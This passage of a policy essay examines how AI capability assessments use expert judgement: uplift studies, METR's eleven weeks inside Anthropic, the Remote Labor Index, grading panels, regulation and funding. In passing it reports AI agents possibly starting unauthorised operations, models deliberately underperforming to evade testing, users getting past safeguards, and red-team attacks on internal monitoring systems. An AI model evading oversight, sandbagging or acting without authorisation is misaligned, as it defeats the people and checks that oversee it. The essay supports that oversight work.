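Five of the eight sets of tasks were multiple choice, so most of this study needed no expert graders either. The two studies used several of the same models, at about the same time, on people with little biological training, so their results probably differed because of what the participants had to do. A model can do nearly all the work of choosing the true statements about an experiment, but participants have to keep cells alive themselves. The comparison is rough, because a ratio of correct answers isn't the same as a ratio of completed procedures, and Zhang and colleagues' technical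 participants could program. Still, an assessor would be wrong to blame automatic scoring for the gap, because Zhang and colleagues would have been measuring work on a screen even if they had paid virologists to mark every answer.

A test of the models alone would also have missed that novices using the models often scored lower than the models did by themselves. The novices could have copied a model's answer, but they had several models to choose from and sometimes trusted the wrong one or their own judgement. For written tasks like these, an uplift study can therefore give a lower figure than a plain benchmark. An assessor who wants an upper limit on what a user could achieve should run both and take the higher result, because future users may be better at knowing when to defer to a model.

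The study also found that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Developers usually run capability tests on a version without safeguards, so those tests don't measure how well the safeguards prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues ran into practical problems that come with human participants. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. For one long task, they gave participants the published paper it was based on, which probably made the group without AI look better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through, so the available models changed during the study, but only 11% of participants used it and it made no significant difference to the results.

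### Judgement tasks in AI research

METR has begun to report the two kinds of test side by side in AI research. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review report, adds that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a passable attempt rather than a design METR would want to run. If so, the models have improved a good deal at the task but have not yet saved METR any work. For an inability argument, the improvement matters more than the verdict that no design was useful, because models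 that went from clearly bad to borderline in a year may be useful in another.

Judging whether a model's evaluation measures anything that METR doesn't already know takes somebody who has seen many evaluations fail. A program could only check whether the evaluation runs, whether it produces a score and perhaps whether stronger models score higher on it.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR used a task of this kind when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had ten business days and used five tasks, including a timed competition in training a small model and a task based on conceptual arguments that had already been rated (METR, 2026). Once the ratings exist, a program can presumably compare a model's scores with them in seconds. The experts' judgement is recorded in advance, as in an answer key, but the task tests taste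 rather than knowledge. This seems a promising way to fit judgement into a short testing window. Its weakness is that recognising a good argument is easier than producing one, and the ability to produce them is what would speed up research.

Trends are harder to establish with these assessments because ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no measurable distance between them to extrapolate. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain harder to establish for tasks that are hard to verify.

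AI developers have reported some evidence about whole tasks. OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by converting models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style time horizons and comparing these with the time horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

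Naam takes this as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The conversion adds error, and two companies' internal tasks may not resemble each other or METR's. If the factor of 33 is right, though, closing the gap would take about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. So if ability at real work grew as fast as benchmark scores, models would be able to do in mid-2028 the real work that the benchmarks suggest they can do now. Naam points out that this ability has been growing more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October, so the delay could be longer. Such a delay would be very valuable to people preparing safeguards, but it wouldn't show that the models can't eventually do the work.

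### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most ambitious expert-judged assessment so far had no tasks to grade. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort equalled about two and a half people working full time. METR staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and how Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly for data analysis.

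Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 1,100 hours, which would cost about $165,000 at $150 an hour. That is slightly less than the 1,200 hours of grading in the earlier cost example. METR spent the time studying whether AI research is accelerating, which is the question assessors care about, instead of grading 200 attempts at proxy tasks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The underlying figure comes mostly from automatic scoring. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When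 METR included other developers' models, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely fitted to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR relied on expert judgement for questions the index could not answer. Benchmarks can show that progress has sped up, but no test suite can show why, or whether it will keep accelerating. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It also thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

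METR limited its main estimate to "well-specified tasks", so eleven weeks of access and a team of experts didn't remove gradability bias. If Anthropic's models have improved faster at work with a clear score than at work without one, the twofold figure overstates how much faster they are improving overall. METR's staff could at least notice and report this limitation, which a benchmark score alone wouldn't reveal.

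Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with an account of its redactions. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

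METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. This ambiguity may make the redactions matter more, because a second team with the same access might well have reached a different figure, and nobody can find out without that access.

METR and Anthropic read the evidence differently on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to a private version of Anthropic's August report, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold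 for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This was a far better use of expert opinion than Anthropic's survey of 16 of its own staff. METR didn't depend on one question with a badly chosen lowest answer, and its people had no stake in a model's release. But the process was slow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of the eleven weeks, and METR assessed that model separately, in its ten business days.

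### Freelance projects judged by people

The best evidence that people can judge whole pieces of work for one model after another comes from outside dangerous-capability testing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected about 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The average project had taken a professional nearly 30 hours. AI agents receive the same brief and files as the freelancer. People then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, since a program could check an animation's length but not whether a client would accept it.

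When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move the top score by about six percentage points in either direction, so Fable's lead is too large to be explained by chance.

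Human judges' standards can drift, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could in principle come from more lenient judging. But the leniency would have to be extreme to explain a sixteenfold increase. The design also limits drift because every judge compares the agent's work with the same finished project by a professional, which serves as a fixed reference. *GDPval* uses a similar comparison for office work.

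The judges' job has probably become harder. In 2025 almost everything the agents produced was plainly inadequate, so two judges would have agreed nearly every time to reject it. Now that agents succeed on 41% of projects, many more projects must be borderline, and experts disagree most about those. The index's judges also have the advantage of comparing each agent's work with a finished project that a client commissioned. A test of weapons skills couldn't offer this, because no client has ever commissioned a legal example of that work.

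### Which pressures were binding

A pressure was binding if it changed what the assessors could do or how strong a conclusion their result can support. The last column of the table is a judgement based on this definition. Most of the assessments faced more than one pressure.

| Assessment | People | Time | Grading | Binding pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen teams of three | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours each | Experts scored written plans | Cost: too few teams to detect a moderate effect |
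| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Hours per person | Experts scored written answers | Cost: groups of 25 were too small |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 8 weeks, then six months to publication | Instruments and sequencing | Time, then cost |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Two months for ten of them; up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Mostly answer keys | Time: newer models overtook those tested |
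| METR's evaluation-design task | METR researchers as graders | Part of one round of tests | Expert marks against a bar | Repeatability: no scale to extrapolate |
| METR inside Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Expert judgement of mixed evidence | Repeatability: outsiders can't see most of the key evidence |
| Remote Labor Index | Human judges for about 240 projects | Repeated for new models since October 2025 | People compared agents' work with professionals' | None that prevented repetition |

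The last column doesn't list disagreement among experts. Such disagreement surely affected the marks in several of these assessments, and METR and Anthropic disagreed openly about a threshold, but it didn't stop anyone from finishing the work or reporting a result. The laboratory trial and most of Zhang and colleagues' study avoided it by measuring outcomes that didn't depend on expert opinion.

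## Funding and rules that could make expert judging routine

Most of the assessments that relied on people were one-off projects, so each new project meant repeating much of the work of raising money, finding specialists and negotiating access. Clinical trials and public examinations routinely use expert judgement on a far larger scale, and AI assessors could copy some of their arrangements.

### Specialists on retainer

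A large trial of a heart drug may involve hundreds of hospitals, whose doctors don't all agree on what counts as a heart attack. So the company running the trial often sets up an adjudication committee of specialists who aren't treating the trial's patients. The committee works from a charter that defines each outcome. For every suspected heart attack, staff prepare a file of test results and remove anything that would reveal which treatment the patient had. Two members typically read the file separately, and if they disagree, a third member or the whole committee decides. The company pays members for their time, whatever they decide.

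A standing panel could judge AI models' work in much the same way. Its members would get any security clearances they needed in advance and receive a yearly retainer for being available at, say, two weeks' notice. The charter would define what counts as a workable plan, and staff would remove the model's name from each answer. This would save an assessor the three weeks of recruiting and briefing in the earlier timetable, and in weapons fields, having the clearances already in place might save months.

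Reading in pairs also costs less. In the earlier cost example, three experts read every answer, at $180,000 per model. If two experts read every answer and a third reads only the 20% on which they disagree, the cost falls to $132,000. The majority verdict is the same, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The assessor loses only the cases where the third expert would have disagreed with the other two, which can matter when a single success would be alarming.

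A government institute is the obvious host for a panel on weapons because it can grant security clearances and store classified material. An independent evaluator or a university could run a panel on AI research. Retainers for 45 specialists at $10,000 each would cost $450,000 a year, before any payment for grading. Some experts would still refuse to take part, particularly those whose employers compete with the developer being tested.

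Adjudication by committee should matter more for AI than it does for drugs. In a 2016 Cochrane review of 47 clinical trials, Ndounga Diakou and colleagues found that committees' verdicts gave, on average, the same estimate of a treatment's effect as the local doctors' own. A trial compares two groups, so doctors who diagnose heart attacks too readily raise the count in both and leave the ratio largely unchanged. But a decision to release an AI model often depends on whether that one model is above or below a line, and a lenient judge can move it across that line.

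By the same reasoning, a panel's shared biases are more harmful, and a standing panel would apply them to one model after another. Members could serve three-year terms, with a third replaced each year, so that the assessor could compare new and remaining members' marks on the same answers.

### Reference answers and trained graders

Examination boards in England have to get thousands of markers to apply one standard to millions of answers within a few weeks. Senior examiners first agree on marks for a set of real answers. Each marker practises on some of these and must then come close enough to the agreed marks on others before starting live work. During live marking, software mixes in more answers with agreed marks, called seeds. A marker who strays too far on these has to stop, and the board can order retraining and have the work marked again.

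An AI assessor can detect changes in a panel's standards by having it grade reference answers and regrade old ones. Exam boards also require graders to pass a test before they begin, and check each grader's work while there is still time to correct mistakes. These steps would make grading more repeatable, and any assessor who already employs graders could adopt them now. Government institutes in several countries could also share one set of pre-graded answers, which would make their results easier to compare.

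Suppose ten graders each mark five reference answers to qualify and later mark three more seeded into their grading, at two hours per answer. Three senior experts each spend four hours per answer agreeing marks for ten reference answers. This takes 280 hours and costs $42,000 for the first model. Each later model needs only a new set of seeded answers, at about $9,000, until the graders start to recognise them. Three seeded answers per grader would reveal only large departures from the experts' agreed marks.

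Exam marking in England suggests that training markers has limits. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, estimated in 2018 that a candidate had about a 96% chance of receiving the grade senior examiners would have given in mathematics, but only a 52% chance in English language and literature. Grades are narrow, and many of the misplaced candidates were probably just one grade out. Still, essays remain hard to mark consistently, even though exam boards have trained markers for decades. In capability assessments, training will probably help most with judging laboratory plans that have definite essential steps, and least with questions of taste, such as whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

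The best objection to training graders to agree is that it will hide real disagreement. A senior examiner's mark in English is a decision about standards, and a board can reasonably impose it to treat candidates alike. But nobody can settle by decree whether an amateur could fill a gap in a plan for a weapon. An assessor could limit the qualifying test to answers with clear faults or merits. For disputed reference answers, she could record the range of senior experts' marks and let graders differ.

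### Starting before the model is finished

Slow tests can begin earlier if assessors have continuing access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a METR team has begun work on these terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

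Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report.

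OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. If they work full time, they will work about 4,000 hours, which would cost roughly $600,000 at $150 an hour.

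One of Apollo's terms could particularly weaken expert judgement. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff often know things about a model's work that scores don't record, such as whether it chooses sensible experiments, and Apollo might have to leave these out even if it finds them persuasive. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

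OpenAI's agreements also focus first on other questions, namely whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch misbehaviour. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A virologist who wants eight weeks with an unreleased model would need a separate agreement.

Experts with access to a company's systems can find a lot in a short time. METR reports in its list of updates that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, labour cost about $18,000 for the first exercise and $36,000 for the second. The experts in both cases were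 looking for faults, which takes less time than showing that a model lacks an ability.

Critics worry that evaluators who work inside a company will adopt its views. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic.

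Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank can't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. Still, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey in detail and disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold. It is unknown whether METR would be as frank about something that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, as would a law that stopped companies from ending their access early.

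Other developers have accepted some of this scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says these companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

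### What laws and promises require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't require expert graders. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to begin imposing fines in August 2026.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities, and lists uplift studies and red-teaming among the acceptable methods. Evaluation teams should combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of the field at risk. Evaluators can qualify, for example, by holding a doctorate,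 having designed a widely used test, or having three years' relevant work experience. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A shortage of experts can therefore excuse a developer from outside testing, and a standing panel would make that excuse much harder to use.

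American rules require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, so access two days before release would also qualify. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

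*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. It suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait, which the company calls an experiment, is 14 days.

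| Measure | Status | Provision on expert judgement | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | None specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance | Open-ended testing, qualified teams, outside evaluators with exceptions | At least 20 business days, as a guide |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role | None specified |
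| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access; no duty to use expert graders | Up to 30 days before release |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The seven-week timetable for ten experts described earlier doesn't fit into 20 business days (four weeks) or 30 calendar days. A smaller test would fit, as would the full test with 40 experts. A 60-day wait would be long enough for the seven-week test, and a 90-day wait would be long enough for something like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. But Amodei's wait concerns a company's use of a model for its own research, so it would delay a public release only if the law applied it to releases too.

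A law can easily set a minimum time, but a developer could meet it without learning much by running its usual benchmarks on the first day and waiting out the other 19. A better rule would depend on what the developer claims. If a company justified releasing a model by claiming it can't help an expert make a new weapon, it would have to provide expert-judged evidence once automatic tests no longer supported that claim. If it accepted that the model might have this ability, it could skip that test and show that its safeguards work.

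Disclosure rules would cost very little. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* already includes criteria on how long a developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. A regulator could require developers to publish both, so that a company that allowed two days to interpret a biology test would have to disclose it.

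The strongest argument against mandatory testing is that it delays releases. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, holding it back for five weeks costs about $96 million, more than 500 times the $180,000 for grading. Users also wait longer for the model's benefits, including better defences against cyberattacks. And a careful company that waits may lose ground to a careless one. A law covering every developer in a country would solve that problem among domestic companies, but not with foreign competitors. To address foreign competition, Amodei proposes combining export controls with negotiations with China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

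These drawbacks are a good reason to begin slow tests early and to limit them to models whose status is in doubt. They are a weaker reason to skip the tests, because the company can continue with safeguards, a staged release or sales to vetted customers while experts work. Amodei also wants existing liability to remain, so that a company that failed to take reasonable care could be liable even if it obeyed an AI law. That would give developers some reason to consult experts even where the rules required only a benchmark.

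### Who pays

In a progress report covering September to November 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, a total of $15 million. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The UK institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, and Congress has allotted roughly $10 million to CAISI, its American counterpart. These sums cover much more than expert judging, but they show how large a programme each body could consider.

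Philanthropic funding has let METR refuse payment from the companies it assesses. Donors can act quickly and without a new law, but they can lose interest just as quickly, and some may own shares in AI companies. Government funding is steadier, and a government can give its own experts security clearance. But ministers who hope to attract AI investment may not welcome a finding that embarrasses an investor, and the UK institute's loss of access in September shows that a well-funded assessor isn't guaranteed access to a model.

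The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay the judges directly, but this creates an obvious conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Companies also pay the committees that adjudicate their clinical trials, but that arrangement has a better reputation. The members don't know which treatment they are judging, they follow a charter written in advance, and a regulator examines the results. An AI developer that hired its own graders could copy the first two protections, but in most countries no regulator would examine the results.

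A levy would make developers pay for expert judging without letting them choose the judges. Drug companies in the United States pay a fee, set by law and now above $4 million, when they submit an application with clinical data, and the Food and Drug Administration chooses the reviewers. Critics complain that the agency has come to depend on these fees, which came with targets for faster reviews, so a levy doesn't remove all pressure. But a company can't withhold its share because it dislikes a verdict. A levy looks like the most independent of the four funding sources, but it needs legislation. Until that exists, a mixture of philanthropy and government money is safer than developers' fees.

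Payment in kind raises a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Some of this dependence is hard to avoid, because an unreleased model runs only where its developer allows. A levy could at least pay for the computing. Anthropic is aiming for 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding.

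### The price of a modest programme

Suppose an assessor judges ten models a year in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. Each field has 20 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. As in the earlier example, three experts each spend two hours judging every attempt, at $150 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | 1,800 attempts, 10,800 hours | $1,620,000 |
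| Computing | $400 per attempt | $720,000 |
| Writing the tasks | 60 tasks at 30 hours each | $270,000 |
| Reference answers | Three per task, each marked by three experts for two hours | $162,000 |
| Retainers | 45 specialists at $10,000 | $450,000 |
| Permanent staff | Six people at $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Security | Locked rooms, separate computers, vetting | $500,000 |
| Total | | About $5.2 million |

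The retainers, salaries and security costs are guesses, and the $400 is what Starace and colleagues estimated for one long attempt by a 2024 model. The total is close to what METR wanted for a single line of work, and about 7% of what METR later raised. It would take half of CAISI's budget. Split among the ten models, it comes to about $520,000 each. A leading developer could easily pay that but a start-up would struggle to, so a levy should probably rise with revenue or spending on computing.

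If experts cost $450 an hour instead of $150, the total rises to $9.3 million. Computing could raise the total more, to about $22.5 million if each attempt cost $10,000, reportedly the most that METR let models spend on one problem. Expert grading would then be only 7% of the total. The table leaves out uplift studies, and a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would add around $450,000 in participants' pay alone.

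The security figure is the most likely to be too low, because every outside body that holds a developer's secrets, or a model's answers about weapons, is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

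Developers have a fair case for strictly limiting what leaves their premises, and a panel of graders can work within those limits. Graders could read answers in the developer's or the government's secure rooms and see only those in their own field. They don't need the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and would do the most damage if stolen. Outsiders who wanted to reproduce the test might need the weights, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference covered by EconoTimes. So some of the rules that protect a model also make it harder for a second team to check the first team's work.

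### Experts only where automatic tests no longer settle the question

An assessor can save specialists for the cases where automatic tests no longer support a claim of inability. One possible order is:

1. Before the model arrives, the assessor writes down the claim at issue and the scores that would support it.
2. A program scores precursor tasks, with thorough elicitation and more than one scaffold. If the model clearly fails a skill that the dangerous task requires, testing in that field stops.
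3. If the model passes or comes close, an autograder marks longer, open-ended work. Experts check a sample that includes failed answers as well as passes.
4. If the result is still in doubt, the panel judges the work.
5. If the panel can't rule the ability out before the planned release, the developer treats the model as having it, and adds safeguards or waits.

The last step is needed because doubt would otherwise favour release. It also gives a developer a reason to provide access early, since an unfinished assessment would count against the developer's plans.

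Assessing ten models a year in three fields requires 30 decisions. If automatic tests and autograders settle 18 of these and the other 12 go to the panel, expert grading falls from 10,800 hours a year to 4,320, or from 240 hours to 96 for each of the 45 specialists. The total cost falls by only about a quarter, to $3.8 million, because most of the remaining expenses are fixed. Staging is therefore more useful for saving experts' time than for saving money. Someone other than the developer should decide which cases go to the panel, because the developer will be tempted to call the automatic results conclusive.

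The design depends heavily on its second step, because a model that fails there due to a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance leaves the process before any specialist has seen its work. The assessor could still send the panel a few cleared cases chosen at random. But if one of the 18 cleared cases is wrong and she sends three, she has only a one-in-six chance of picking it, even if the panel would always recognise the mistake. Those three extra cases would take 1,080 hours and cost $162,000. Random checks can expose a filter that often goes wrong, but probably not one that fails once a year.

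Developers could also abuse the default. A company that wanted to avoid expert judging could declare every model dangerous, apply its usual safeguards and release it. This is safer than claiming without evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but only if the safeguards hold. Over time nobody would know how capable the models were, and a government preparing for the next generation would have to guess. An assessor could guard against this by sending each field's panel at least one model a year, whatever its developer claimed.

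As automatic tests saturate, more cases will need experts. If all 30 cases did, each specialist would be back to 240 hours a year, about six weeks full-time, which people with other jobs may not accept. The assessor could write harder precursor tasks, recruit more specialists, or accept that some claims of inability are no longer worth testing and rely on the default for those.

Models may also become too capable for experts to judge, though this hasn't happened in every area. METR's staff, for example, could still tell that the evaluations that models designed weren't useful. Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But leading models already score higher than most specialists on short biology questions, and a panel of those specialists might reject good answers that it couldn't follow.

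Some methods, such as debate, can help weaker judges choose correctly. In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations from the story, which software verified, and this made false claims easier to expose. Debaters couldn't do the same when arguing about whether a new pathogen would spread, because there is no text that contains the answer.

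For the worst weapons, no safe experiment can replace expert judges. If a panel does poorly even on harmless questions with known answers, its verdict that a model is incapable shouldn't count for much. The developer would then have to fall back on the fifth step and treat the model as dangerous.
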